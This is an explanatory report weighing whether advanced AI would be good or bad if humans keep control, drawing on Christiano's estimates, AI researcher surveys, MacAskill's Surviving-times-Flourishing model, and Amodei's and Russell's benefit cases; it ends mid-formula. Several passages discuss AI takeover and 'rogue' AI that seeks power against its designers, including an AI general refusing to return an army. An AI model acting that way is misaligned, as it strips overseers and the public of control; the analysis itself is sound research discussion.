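# Would advanced AI be good or bad if humans stay in control?

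## What is being asked, and what the assumption rules out

Advanced AI means artificial intelligence that can do most or all economically useful work at least as well as people. Many writers call it artificial general intelligence, or AGI. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, describes a strong version in which systems are smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for days or weeks, and run in millions of copies at once. He wrote that such systems could be one or two years away, or considerably further.

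This report asks whether advanced AI would be mainly good or mainly bad, for whom, and compared with what, if humanity survives and humans keep the final say over what happens. This assumption rules out an AI takeover, in which AI systems that do not share human aims come to govern the world, whether or not people die. Much of the argument about advanced AI concerns the chance of such a takeover.

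How likely a person thinks AI takeover is does not determine whether they expect advanced AI to be good or bad under human control. An economist may regard takeover as science fiction and still expect mass unemployment. An AI researcher may put takeover at even odds and expect most diseases to disappear if humans stay in control. The researcher is more worried than the economist about takeover but more optimistic about life under human control.

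### Conditional and unconditional estimates

The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, to bypass surgery for a patient with severe heart disease. The patient can ask the surgeon how likely death is during the operation, and what life will be like if the operation succeeds. The second answer is a conditional estimate because it covers only the cases in which the patient survives, whereas an unconditional estimate also counts the deaths. A surgeon can say without contradiction that the operation is dangerous and that people who survive it usually do well.

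The two kinds of estimate fit together through expected value, which is the average of the possible outcomes' values, each weighted by its probability:

E[V] = P(S) · E[V | S] + P(not S) · E[V | not S]

V is the value of the future, on whatever scale one uses to judge it. S is the event that the assumption holds, meaning that humanity survives and humans keep the final say. P(S) is the probability that the assumption holds, and P(not S) is the probability that it fails. E stands for expected value, and the vertical bar means "given that". E[V], on the left, is the expected value of the future whether or not the assumption holds. This report is about E[V | S], the expected value of the future given that it does.

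*Introducing Better Futures* (2025), an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill for the research organisation Forethought, uses a similar split. MacAskill puts the chance of avoiding catastrophe this century above 80%, but he thinks the future would then have less than 10% of the value of the best feasible one. If we use 80% and 10% and give catastrophe a value of zero, the expected value is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0, or 8% of the best feasible value. Someone who gives humanity only a 16% chance of avoiding catastrophe, but expects survivors to reach half of the best feasible value, would also arrive at 8%. These two people have the same unconditional estimate but disagree sharply about the question in this report.

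S depends on who has the final say, which is a little different from MacAskill's dividing line. Forethought's *Better Futures* defines survival as avoiding a near-total loss of value, so its catastrophe term is close to zero by definition. Kind AI rulers would make the "not S" term positive, and a cruel human regime could make parts of the "S" term zero or negative.

Bostrom's simplest model shows how much the case for launching superintelligence depends on the conditional estimate, which here is how long people would live if the launch succeeded. Without superintelligence, the average person alive today has about 40 years left. With it, Bostrom supposes, medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If the launch has a probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever (1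 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, or x is below about 97%. If success brought only 60 years, the limit would be one third. The 1,400-year figure is an input to the model, and it assumes that somebody develops the treatments and that whoever controls the AI lets everyone have them.

V also depends on whose lives count. Bostrom's calculation covers only people who already exist. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith raises the possibility that AI systems are moral patients, beings whose interests matter for their own sake. In that case, some forms of human control over them would be unjust, and a future that is comfortable for people could still contain a great wrong.

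### Three meanings of "humans remain in control"

On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, called on nations to agree that humans must always retain control over AI systems. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), the announcement from the Prime Minister's Office, asks for AI that "does what we want", with people able to step in when it goes wrong. In it, Burnham adds a separate condition, that elected governments serving the public must shape AI's future.

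*No takeover* is the weakest sense in which humans stay in control. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, where regaining it is extremely costly or impossible, and notes that experts differ greatly on how likely this is. For Carlsmith, an AI is "rogue" if it seeks power in ways that neither its user nor its designer intended, and control is lost when rogue AIs hold most of the power in the world and people have been killed or pushed aside. If people freely let AIs run the companies, courts and armies, and the AIs never go rogue, Carlsmith does not count this as a takeover, even though humans no longer decide very much.

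*Human command* requires more, namely that at least one human gives the orders and the AI systems carry them out.

*Popular control* means that people in general can still steer their societies. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. On their account, control is always relative to who holds it and at what level, so one group can control a situation in which another group has lost control. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats the control of AI as a problem of collective choice and adds the practical questions of who takes part, at which stages of building and using AI, and how their input comes to influence the result.

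Humans can stay in control of AI while most people have no control over their government. Suppose a dictator's army, police and tax office all run on AI that obeys every order. No AI has gone rogue, so there is no takeover. It would be accurate to say that humans remain in control of AI, though almost everyone living under the regime would find that description absurd. In a similar case that Carlsmith discusses, an AI general that conquers a neighbouring country because the dictator wanted it conquered need not be a rogue AI, but it would become one if it refused to hand the army back.

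The public can also lose control without a dictator. In what writers call gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence because economies, states and cultures stop depending on them.

The assumption requires that AI does not take over and that humans remain in command, so a full handover to AI falls outside S. It does not require popular control, so the dictatorship falls inside S. Requiring popular control as well would settle much of the dispute in advance, because several of the gravest worries about obedient AI are about who gets to command it.

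The assumption therefore leaves a good deal of danger. Amodei asks what a national security adviser should fear if a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" appeared, and lists five worries. The country might be hostile. Even if it follows instructions, terrorists might use it to cause destruction. If a dictator or a company built it, they might use it to seize power. Even if it threatens nobody and simply takes part in the economy, it might cause mass unemployment or radically concentrate wealth. Lastly, the speed of change might destabilise societies in ways nobody planned. The assumption rules out the hostile country and any attack that wipes out humanity, but not an engineered plague that kills a tenth of the world's people.

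### Good compared with what?

Whether the outcome is "good" also depends on what it is compared with. The obvious comparison is with how well off people are now. Another is with a future without advanced AI, in which medicine and incomes would presumably keep improving at about their old pace and old dangers would persist. Bostrom stresses the dangers. About 170,000 people die every day from disease, ageing and other causes, and other powerful technologies may add to the risk of catastrophe. The comparison with a future without advanced AI is more relevant to deciding whether to build it at all.

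The remaining baseline is the best achievable future. MacAskill suggests that people who try to picture utopia may describe a society like ours without its worst flaws and with plenty of what we already want. The improvement from today's world to that utopia might be very small compared with the improvement from that utopia to the best feasible futures.

Whether an outcome counts as good depends on what it is compared with. Suppose the best achievable future scores 100, a continuation of today's world scores 2, and a future without advanced AI scores 4. An outcome that scores 10 is then five times as good as the present and more than twice as good as a future without advanced AI, but it loses nine tenths of what was possible. One person can call it a triumph and another a tragedy even if they agree on the facts. A dictatorship with excellent hospitals might score 3, which is better than the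 present but worse than the free, slower-moving future without advanced AI that people gave up to get it.

Comparing an outcome with the best achievable future is hard because, as MacAskill concedes, we have almost no idea what that future would look like. Any estimate of what percentage of its value we would achieve therefore depends more on a theory of value than on observation. Comparing an outcome with the present is more reliable, but it is also the easiest test to pass.

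### Five worlds

*Five Worlds of AI*, by the computer scientists Scott Aaronson and Boaz Barak (2023), describes five extreme cases of how AI could turn out, without giving probabilities. In one, AI-Fizzle, progress stalls and AI ends up somewhat like nuclear power, useful but disappointing. This report leaves that case out because advanced AI never arrives in it. The other four differ in whether civilisation recognisably continues and whether the result is good.

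| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| Civilisation recognisably continues | Futurama | AI-Dystopia |
| Civilisation does not recognisably continue | Singularia | Paperclipalypse |

In Futurama, AI is a tool that matches many human experts at a fraction of the cost, and people use it to reduce poverty and widen access to food, healthcare and education. In AI-Dystopia, governments and companies use much the same technology for surveillance, and a tiny elite grows rich while masses of people lose their jobs. People also lose the ability to resist oppression by refusing or subverting orders. This is why the obedient army in the dictator example is worse than a human one, whose soldiers sometimes refuse to shoot. In Singularia, self-improving AIs act like benevolent gods toward people, and in Paperclipalypse similar AIs wipe out humanity through hostility or indifference.

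The assumption excludes Paperclipalypse and seems to exclude Singularia too, since a benevolent god has the final say there. It therefore rules out a good world as well as the worst one. That leaves Futurama and AI-Dystopia, and the technology does not determine which one we get. Aaronson and Barak add that the same future might be Futurama to some people and AI-Dystopia to others, much as people now disagree over whether modern civilisation is mainly a story of escape from poverty or of persisting inequality. That disagreement is partly about which baseline to use and partly about whose life to look at.

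None of the five worlds describes a future in which AI changes civilisation beyond recognition while humans stay in command. Amodei's country of geniuses could bring that about if it took orders from people. Many of the most hopeful and most fearful forecasts that assume human control describe this kind of future.

Forecasters only slightly favour Futurama, the better of the two remaining worlds, over AI-Dystopia. On *Which of Scott Aaronson's five AI worlds will come to pass?* (2024), a question on the public forecasting site Metaculus, 245 participants gave Futurama 29.9%, AI-Dystopia 26.3% and Singularia 18.3%. If the outcome is either Futurama or AI-Dystopia, these figures make Futurama about 53% likely. This conditional estimate is rough because the question will not resolve until 2050 and the line between the two worlds is partly a matter of taste.

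### Why alignment does not settle the question

The alignment problem is the problem of making AI systems do what their operators intend. Solving it would make AI takeover much less likely, but in *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, the researcher Ajeya Cotra warns against assuming that it would also deliver a good future. Even perfect alignment means only that AI systems will not want to deliberately disregard their designers' intent.

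People supply the intent that an aligned system serves, so the same system would help a hospital improve its diagnoses or a secret police improve its files. Carlsmith's definition of a solution to alignment requires that some humans have access to the main benefits of superintelligence, but not that anyone uses them. By this definition, alignment has succeeded even if the people in charge could cure cancer with their AI and choose to do something else, or if a totalitarian regime uses it mostly for bad ends.

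A bad result can also happen without anyone wanting it. If ten thousand firms each tell an obedient AI to cut costs, and each AI does so, the firms together may put a large part of the workforce out of a job.

One reply is to define alignment more strictly. Carlsmith uses "complete alignment" for AI that fully shares the values we would endorse after ideal reflection, and AI of that kind would come much closer to guaranteeing a good outcome. But "we" covers people who disagree, perhaps even after reflection, and Carlsmith does not think the main benefits require anything so demanding. A better reply is that aligned AI could improve what its operators want. Carlsmith puts great weight on safe, superintelligent help with governance, coordination and hard ethical choices. A ruler with an honest adviser wiser than any minister might well choose better, but would have to ask for advice and then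 listen to it. Carlsmith takes the possibility that this fails seriously enough to allow that a future shaped by a rogue AI with decent values could turn out better than one shaped by a human dictator.

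## Published estimates with and without the assumption

Many people have published estimates of the chance that humans lose control of advanced AI, but few have published estimates of how things would go if humans keep control. A reader who wants the conditional estimate usually has to derive it from an unconditional one, by removing the cases in which humans lose control and rescaling the rest to add up to 100%. Deciding which cases to remove is harder than the arithmetic, because most forecasters drew up their categories to answer other questions.

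### Christiano's figures without takeover

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, published a set of guesses in 2023. They are old for the field, but few others are detailed enough to analyze part by part.

Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, with 15 points from AI systems that humans build and 7 from even smarter systems that those AIs go on to build. He gave a 20% chance that most humans would die within ten years of AI becoming powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounted for 11 of those 20 points, so most people survive in roughly half of the takeovers he had in mind. The other 9 points came from causes such as more destructive war or terrorism.

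He also gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly mess up its future within the same ten years. That total consists of the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for all other permanent mistakes. His examples of such mistakes are people driving themselves crazy, a permanent dystopia and unwise commitments.

Takeover therefore makes up slightly less than half of the 46%. Here is what happens to the rest when one removes it and rescales:

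| Outcome | All cases | Without takeover | Without takeover or mass death |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | – | – |
| Most people die by another route | 9% | 12% | – |
| Some other irreversible failure | 15% | 19% | 22% |
| None of these | 54% | 69% | 78% |

Without takeover, 24 of the remaining 78 cases are bad, or about 31%. Without the other mass deaths as well, 15 of the remaining 69 are bad, or about 22%.

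The relevant figure depends on how many of the mass deaths are extinctions, since the assumption excludes extinction but not a war that kills six people in ten. Christiano later said that he had treated mass death and extinction as about equally likely outside takeover, and that this was imprecise. If they are about equally likely, the figure is close to 22%. If only half of the 9 percentage points were extinctions, it would be about 27%.

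The subtraction works because Christiano built the 46% by adding up categories that do not overlap. The resulting 31% describes worlds in which no takeover happens, which differ from worlds in which somebody prevents one. If somebody prevented all 22 takeovers in every hundred cases, and the rescued worlds went wrong as often as the others, the total would still be 31%. If half of the rescued worlds went wrong, it would be 35%. MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives a reason to expect the higher figure, which is that a world in need of rescue is more likely to be badly coordinated.

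"None of these" is also a much broader category than "good", because it includes every future that people could still put right, even some rather miserable ones.

These numbers are too rough to rely on heavily. Christiano told readers to treat them as having half a significant figure and said that he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, a much wider gap than the one between 22% and 31%. Only his 15% for takeover by human-built AI related to his day job, and he did not recommend deferring even to that. The other 15%, for miscellaneous irreversible failures, makes up most of the conditional estimate, and he had thought about it only in passing.

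Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, replied with his own guesses, many of them close to Christiano's. Ngo took this similarity mainly as a sign of how little information such numbers contain. But he was more sceptical about disasters that do not involve takeover. He thought the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort.

If Ngo is right, the conditional estimate should fall well below 22%. A takeover involves an opponent actively working to bring it about, whereas people could go crazy or make foolish commitments without anyone wanting them to, and there would be many chances to notice and correct the mistake. The argument is weaker against permanent dystopia, because a ruler with an obedient AI army might put a great deal of effort into making it last.

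### What AI researchers expected in 2023

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the views of 2,778 researchers, a much larger sample than Christiano and Ngo. In October 2023, the team invited about 20,000 people who had recently published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals, and 15% replied. The team kept the invitation vague about the topic and paid participants, which should reduce any tendency for worried researchers to reply more often than others. Most questions went to a random subset of respondents, but nearly everyone answered the one most relevant here.

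For that question, respondents had to assume that "high-level machine intelligence" will exist at some point, meaning unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. This definition is somewhat stronger than the earlier one of advanced AI. Respondents divided 100% among five classes of long-run impact on humanity. The *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, a summary from the research group that ran the survey, gives the mean and median of the 2,704 answers for each class. The last column of the table removes the worst class from the means and rescales the rest.

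| Long-run impact | Mean | Median | Mean, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely good (e.g. rapid growth in human flourishing) | 23% | 10% | 25% |
| On balance good | 29% | 25% | 32% |
| More or less neutral | 21% | 20% | 23% |
| On balance bad | 18% | 15% | 20% |
| Extremely bad (e.g. human extinction) | 9% | 5% | – |

The medians add up to only 75% because each is the middle answer for its own class, so only the means can sensibly be rescaled. Good outcomes are about twice as likely as bad ones before rescaling (52% against 27%) and nearly three times as likely afterwards (57% against 20%). The remaining probability after rescaling, about 23%, goes to a neutral result.

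Grace and colleagues report that 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. But 48% of those who leaned optimistic still gave at least a 5% chance to extremely bad outcomes, and 59% of those who leaned pessimistic gave at least a 5% chance to extremely good ones.

The rescaled column is only a rough guide to what these researchers would have said about a future under human control, because it removes every "extremely bad" outcome, and some of those could happen with humans in control. A worldwide human tyranny, for example, would surely count as extremely bad. The bad share would stay at 27% if all the extremely bad outcomes were of this kind, and would fall to 20% if they were all extinctions or takeovers. Grace and colleagues suspect that most of them are extinction or something similar, because people gave much the same answers when asked about extinction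 directly, and this favours a figure nearer 20%.

Even 20% is not a strict lower limit, though, because removing the worst class may not remove every AI takeover. Some respondents may have put a mild takeover under "on balance bad", and someone who looks forward to benevolent machine rulers may have put one under "extremely good".

Averaging the answers before rescaling them causes another problem. Suppose one researcher gives 80% to good outcomes and 0% to extremely bad ones, while a second gives 5% to good outcomes and 80% to extremely bad ones. If the extremely bad outcomes do not happen, the first expects a good result with 80% probability and the second with 25%, which averages to about 53%. Rescaling their averaged answers gives 71% instead, because the second researcher put only 20% on the remaining outcomes and so counts for less. If people who fear extinction also tend to be more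 pessimistic about the remaining outcomes, the 57% in the table is too high. Grace and colleagues have released the anonymised answers, so somebody could rescale each respondent's answers before averaging them.

The answers to the survey's more specific questions cannot be used to separate the risk under human control from the risk of losing control. Some respondents gave the probability that "future AI advances" would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment. Their median was 5% and their mean 16.2%. A different random group gave the probability that human inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and their median was 10% and their mean 19.4%. Inability to control AI is only one of the ways AI advances could cause this outcome, so its probability cannot be higher. Subtracting the second mean from the first to estimate the risk that would remain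 under human control therefore gives an impossible result of about −3 percentage points.

AI Impacts' *How bad a future do ML researchers expect?* (2023) reports mean probabilities from the 2022 wave of the survey of 24%, 26%, 18%, 17% and 14%, from the best class of outcomes to the worst. Excluding extremely bad outcomes and rescaling gives 59% good, 21% neutral and 20% bad. These conditional figures hardly changed between 2022 and 2023, even though the average probability of extremely bad outcomes fell by about a third. The 2022 survey covered only two of the six venues surveyed in 2023, but Grace and colleagues found that researchers from the old and new venues held similar opinions. Researchers seem to have changed their minds about how likely a catastrophe is, but not about what would happen without one.

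#### Objections to the survey

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take the survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them are written from the perspective of people who already fear for humanity's existence. Some questions require respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He also doubts that most respondents analyze the risks carefully before answering.

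The objection about assuming the technology is a good one when estimating how much danger AI poses overall. It matters less here, because a question about life with advanced AI has to assume that advanced AI arrives. Dietterich's doubt about careful analysis is more damaging, and it applies equally to hopeful and fearful answers. Grace and colleagues concede that their respondents are experts in AI, not in forecasting. They also mention a study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. AI researchers may be less easily swayed, but a difference of a few percentage points is still too small to read much into.

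Katja Grace replied to the critics that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, even if the survey should not be the only source of information. AI Impacts' *FAQ* adds that researchers who had given little thought to the social impact of very advanced machines gave the same median estimate for extinction or disempowerment as everyone else, 5%. So an influx of researchers already worried about AI does not explain that number.

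Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, complained to Scientific American that the survey left out the main conferences on AI and ethics. The omission might affect the conditional estimate more than the unconditional one, because people who study discrimination and misuse focus on the harm that humans do with AI systems they control.

Respondents answered less than a year after ChatGPT was released, and AI has advanced a great deal since. In October 2025, AI Impacts wrote that it had run the survey again in 2024 and that results were "coming soon".

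The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a more recent panel's answers to a looser question, collected in April and May 2026. Of the experts, 57.5% expected AI to have a somewhat or very positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, as did 69.8% of the superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting events.

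These figures are shares of people, not probabilities, so they don't confirm the 57% above. The 20-year period also ends in 2046. If AI that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work arrives this century, the median expert expects the panel to recognise it by 2050, so many of the experts may have been picturing a world that did not yet have advanced AI.

#### The bad outcomes that researchers worry about

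The five outcome classes do not show what kind of bad future people had in mind. A separate question in the 2023 survey comes closer. Grace and colleagues gave 1,345 respondents a list of eleven worrying scenarios and asked how much concern each deserved over the next thirty years. The shares who answered "substantial" or "extreme" were highest for these:

- the spread of false information, such as deepfakes (86%)
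- the manipulation of public opinion on a large scale (79%)
- dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses (73%)
- authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations (73%)
- worse economic inequality (71%)

All five can happen while humans stay firmly in control of their AI systems. In most of them, people cause the harm through the AI they control. Fewer respondents, 47%, were as concerned that near-full automation would leave most people economically powerless.

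Grace and colleagues point out that a person may call a scenario concerning because it would be disastrous or because it is likely, and the answers do not distinguish the two. The list therefore does not show that researchers regard deepfakes as a worse prospect than extinction. It does show that these researchers would still have plenty to worry about if humans stayed in control.

### What people who work on AI risk expect

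In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in the field of preventing AI catastrophe, surveyed attendees. Among the 59 covered by the published results, the median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. Individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%.

Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted the field to do more work on AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to set up something like a permanent authoritarian state. Respondents also leaned towards more work on making good futures better. They leaned very slightly towards less work on takeover by misaligned AI, mostly because of those who expect advanced AI to arrive later.

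So a group that puts the chance of catastrophe at one in four also thinks its field has neglected a danger that would remain even if AI always obeyed. But a person may believe that misaligned AI is the greater threat and still want the next million dollars to go to preventing human takeover, because far fewer people work on it. One also cannot simply subtract the 25%, because respondents disagreed about what "disempowerment" means. Some said that it need not make the future bad, and one wondered how much control most of us have over our time even now.

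The survey has a serious selection problem because the organisers chose the guests and the results include only those who agreed to publication. One critic argued that the guest list favoured a particular cluster of views, that the organisers circulated memos urging more attention to human takeover, and that the survey then found agreement with those memos. An organiser replied that attendees had voted the memos up themselves and that many had probably answered the survey before reading them. Both accounts could be true, and either way the 73% is evidence about one influential circle, not experts in general.

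Estimates of extinction risk from AI depend heavily on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered an adapted version of the AI Impacts extinction question. Their average answer before the event began was 50.5%, about three times the researchers' average of 16.2%. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 forecasting exercise in which the median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%. The wording differed, and the Harvard question also counted severe disempowerment, but no plausible difference in wording accounts for a gap that large. Assuming that humans stay in control sets aside the part of the subject on which groups disagree most.

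Some people who take AI risk seriously already place most of it outside misaligned AI. A reviewer of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, estimates the chance that misaligned AI kills or disempowers everyone by multiplying five steps. The reviewer gives 90% to people building superintelligent agents, 30% to ordinary training failing to align them, 30% to better methods failing as well, 40% to nobody shutting the project down after a near miss, and 80% to the AI being able to finish the job:

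0.9 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.8 ≈ 0.026

Each figure after the first assumes that the earlier steps have already gone badly. The result is 2.6%. The same reviewer puts the chance of AI causing extinction or permanent disempowerment in other ways, through how people use it, at about 8%. If the two risks do not overlap, removing misaligned AI leaves about three quarters of the reviewer's total risk, compared with just over half when takeover is removed from Christiano's figures. The assumption also excludes the part of the 8% that is extinction, but the reviewer does not say how large that part is.

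A well-known weakness of multiplying guesses this way is that every extra step lowers the answer, and the steps do not fail independently if the guesses share an error. Doubling both the chance that ordinary training fails and the chance that better methods fail would give an estimate of about 10%, which is higher than the figure for all the other routes.

### MacAskill's two factors

William MacAskill is a partial exception to the rule that people do not publish conditional estimates. His model for Forethought, whose numbers the previous section used, is

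expected value = Surviving × Flourishing

Surviving is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Flourishing is the share of the best feasible value that the future reaches if catastrophe is avoided, so it is already a conditional estimate.

In the model, MacAskill's illustrative values of 0.8 for Surviving and 0.1 for Flourishing give an expected value of 8% of the best feasible future. Raising Surviving to 1 lifts this to 10%, a gain of 2 percentage points. Raising Flourishing to 1 instead lifts it to 80%, a gain of 72 points, or 36 times as much. Raising Flourishing from 0.1 to only 0.125 would add as much as removing every risk to survival.

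Assuming that humans stay in control produces roughly the first of these gains, because it guarantees survival and changes nothing else. By MacAskill's numbers, the assumption therefore barely improves the expected future.

This result depends heavily on the inputs. If we write S for Surviving and F for Flourishing, the gain from perfect flourishing divided by the gain from perfect survival is

S(1 − F) / [(1 − S)F]

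which equals 1 when S and F are the same. Whichever factor is lower offers the larger gain. With S at 0.99 and F at 0.01, MacAskill's most extreme example, the ratio is 9,801. For the pessimist in the previous section, with S at 0.16 and F at 0.5, perfect survival would add 42 points and perfect flourishing only 8. That person would regard the assumption as a miracle.

MacAskill is not very sure of the first factor. *A Reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It Everyone Dies* quotes him as calling the risk of AI takeover high but not extremely high, with 1% to 40% as an example of the range. If takeover were the only way to fail and Flourishing stayed at 10%, the expected value would run from 9.9% down to 6% of the best feasible future. Raising takeover risk from 1% to 40% would therefore cut the expected value by less than half, while raising Flourishing from 10% to 50% would multiply it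 by five.

The second factor, Flourishing, therefore accounts for nearly all of the result, yet it has less evidence behind it. MacAskill sets it so low because he thinks a near-best future is a narrow target that people may well not aim for. Even if he is right and the possible gain is large, it doesn't follow that anyone knows how to achieve it. He thinks Flourishing is probably harder to improve than Surviving, and he considers this the strongest argument against his approach.

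MacAskill's 10% and Christiano's 22% to 31% also conflict less than they seem to. Christiano estimated the probability that the future goes irreversibly wrong, while MacAskill estimated the average share of possible value that people obtain. A future at 10% of the best feasible value could be wonderful by today's standards, and Christiano might well have counted it among the 54% of cases in which nothing went irreversibly wrong.

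### What the public worries about

In the spring 2026 forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute, 42.0% of the public expected AI to have a positive impact on the United States over the next 20 years, more than 15 percentage points below the share of experts who did. The other 58% included people who expected a neutral effect or had no clear view.

The Institute also asked whether AI would make people better or worse at particular things. Among the public, 66.7% thought people would become worse at forming meaningful relationships, and 48.6% thought people would become better at solving problems. The public was almost evenly split on making difficult decisions, with 39% expecting people to get worse and 36.9% expecting them to get better.

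None of these worries depends on an AI takeover. A man who talks to a chatbot every evening instead of calling his brother has lost something, even though the chatbot does exactly what he wants. Guaranteeing human control over AI would not obviously change this habit.

Among experts, 68.4% share the worry about relationships, so it does not explain why the public is gloomier than they are. The two groups differ much more over how AI will affect people's thinking. Of the experts, 58.3% expect AI to help people make difficult decisions and 72.7% expect it to help them solve problems. Experts may picture a person with a very good adviser, while much of the public pictures a person who has stopped thinking. Both outcomes seem possible under human control, perhaps for different people in the same workplace.

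Grace and colleagues compare their survey with older polls about more familiar dangers. In a 2023 YouGov poll of 1,000 people, 85% were concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, the most common concern, and half were concerned about AI causing unemployment. In a Harvard CAPS/Harris poll of 2,068 registered American voters, about 80% were concerned about misinformation and 68% about mass unemployment. In a Gallup poll, 75% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs. Grace and colleagues suggest that the results vary partly because some questions made the problem sound more severe than others did.

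Judging by these answers, much of the public's pessimism would remain even if humans were guaranteed to stay in control, because people can spread false information, eliminate jobs and weaken friendships with AI that works as intended. It is harder to say how much would remain, since someone who fears both unemployment and extinction might be much less pessimistic if unemployment were the only worry. To measure that, a pollster would have to ask the same people for their overall view twice, the second time telling them to suppose that AI never escapes human control.

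## The view that AI under human control would be a very large gain

The public worries mostly about losing what people already have, while optimists care more about gaining what nobody has yet, above all a life without serious disease. Optimists usually promise long life and great wealth together, but the two are worth very different amounts.

### Faster science and longer lives

The best-known version of the case is Amodei's *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He admits that AI companies like his can sound like propagandists when they talk about its benefits, but he gives reasons for his numbers, so readers can check some of them.

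Amodei asks how much faster each kind of work would go with more intelligence, and what would get in the way. Cells grow at a fixed speed, some data do not exist, some systems are chaotic, and laws and habits constrain people. A million brilliant particle physicists might still have to wait for a bigger accelerator.

Amodei thinks these obstacles matter less in biology than many biologists believe. Perhaps one major discovery a year, usually a new tool or technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and often the same few people make several of them. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could edit genes with it. Amodei infers that a lack of ingenuity held the field back. He guesses that such discoveries would come at least ten times as fast if AI did a biologist's whole job, including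 designing and directing experiments. Biology would then make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He doubts that it could make a century's progress in a single year, because experiments take time and researchers have to repeat them.

He expects that in that decade or so, medicine will prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, prevent Alzheimer's and cure most mental illness. He also thinks it could cut cancer cases and deaths by 95% or more and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

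Amodei relies on past trends for the last two figures. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and another century at that pace would cut them by 87%, which is not far from 95%. The trend in lifespan is a much weaker guide. Life expectancy rose from about 40 to 75 years in the twentieth century, largely because fewer children died, and that gain can't be repeated. Reaching 150 would require slowing ageing. Amodei acknowledges this difference and points to drugs that lengthen the maximum lifespan of rats by 25–50%, and to turtles that live for 200 years. These examples make a much longer human life plausible, but they don't support his claim that it is "on trend".

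In his later essays, Amodei worries more about how advanced AI is developed, but he hasn't lowered his estimate of how much good it could do. In January 2026 he still saw a "hugely better world" ahead, but he warned that very fast progress in biology could go wrong, for example if attempts to make people smarter also made them unstable or hungry for power. By September, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) was calling on companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risks depend on what builders and governments do.

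### Rich-country living standards for everyone

The computer scientist Stuart Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, puts a price on a more ordinary hope. Suppose that AI raised everyone on Earth to a living standard that people in a rich country would call respectable, which he takes to be the 88th percentile in the United States. World output would have to rise almost tenfold, from $76 trillion to $750 trillion a year. Russell discounts future income at 5% a year, which means that later dollars count for less. The present value of the extra income is then

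(750 − 76) / 0.05 ≈ 13,500 trillion dollars

or $13.5 quadrillion. It falls to $9.4 quadrillion if the change takes ten years to phase in, and to $6.8 quadrillion if it takes twenty.

The last tenfold rise in output per person took from 1820 to 2010 and needed railways, electricity, oil and computers. Russell argues that the next one would need no revolutionary inventions besides AI, which would apply existing knowledge more effectively and on a larger scale. A town that wanted a bridge could have software agents design it and robots build it, without hiring layers of contractors. But Russell expects land, human attention and perhaps raw materials to become relatively more expensive, so a house by the sea might remain unaffordable even if it cost almost nothing to build.

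Russell's target also assumes a fair distribution, since everyone reaches the same standard of living and most of the gain therefore goes to people who are poor now. The technology doesn't guarantee this, and Russell warns that companies, elites or countries may try to hoard AI and its benefits.

Amodei is less confident about ending poverty than about curing disease, because intelligence may be less effective against corruption and weak institutions than against biological problems. Output per person is about $2,000 a year in sub-Saharan Africa and $75,000 in the United States. His "dream scenario" is growth of 20% a year in the developing world, half of it from better economic decisions and half from the spread of new technology. Ten years of that growth would multiply output about sixfold, bringing sub-Saharan Africa to roughly $12,000 per person if its population did not grow. He is more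 hopeful about health, and guesses that perhaps half of the medical benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years of powerful AI. One-time vaccines are much easier to distribute than drugs people need every time they fall ill.

### What riches and long life are worth

A tenfold rise in income does not make a person ten times better off. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) built a model that accounts for this. He built it to study how much risk of human extinction people should accept in return for faster growth, but it can also show what the growth is worth when there is no such risk.

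Jones measures the wellbeing in one year of a person's life with a standard utility function:

u(c) = ū + c^(1−γ) / (1 − γ), or u(c) = ū + ln c when γ = 1

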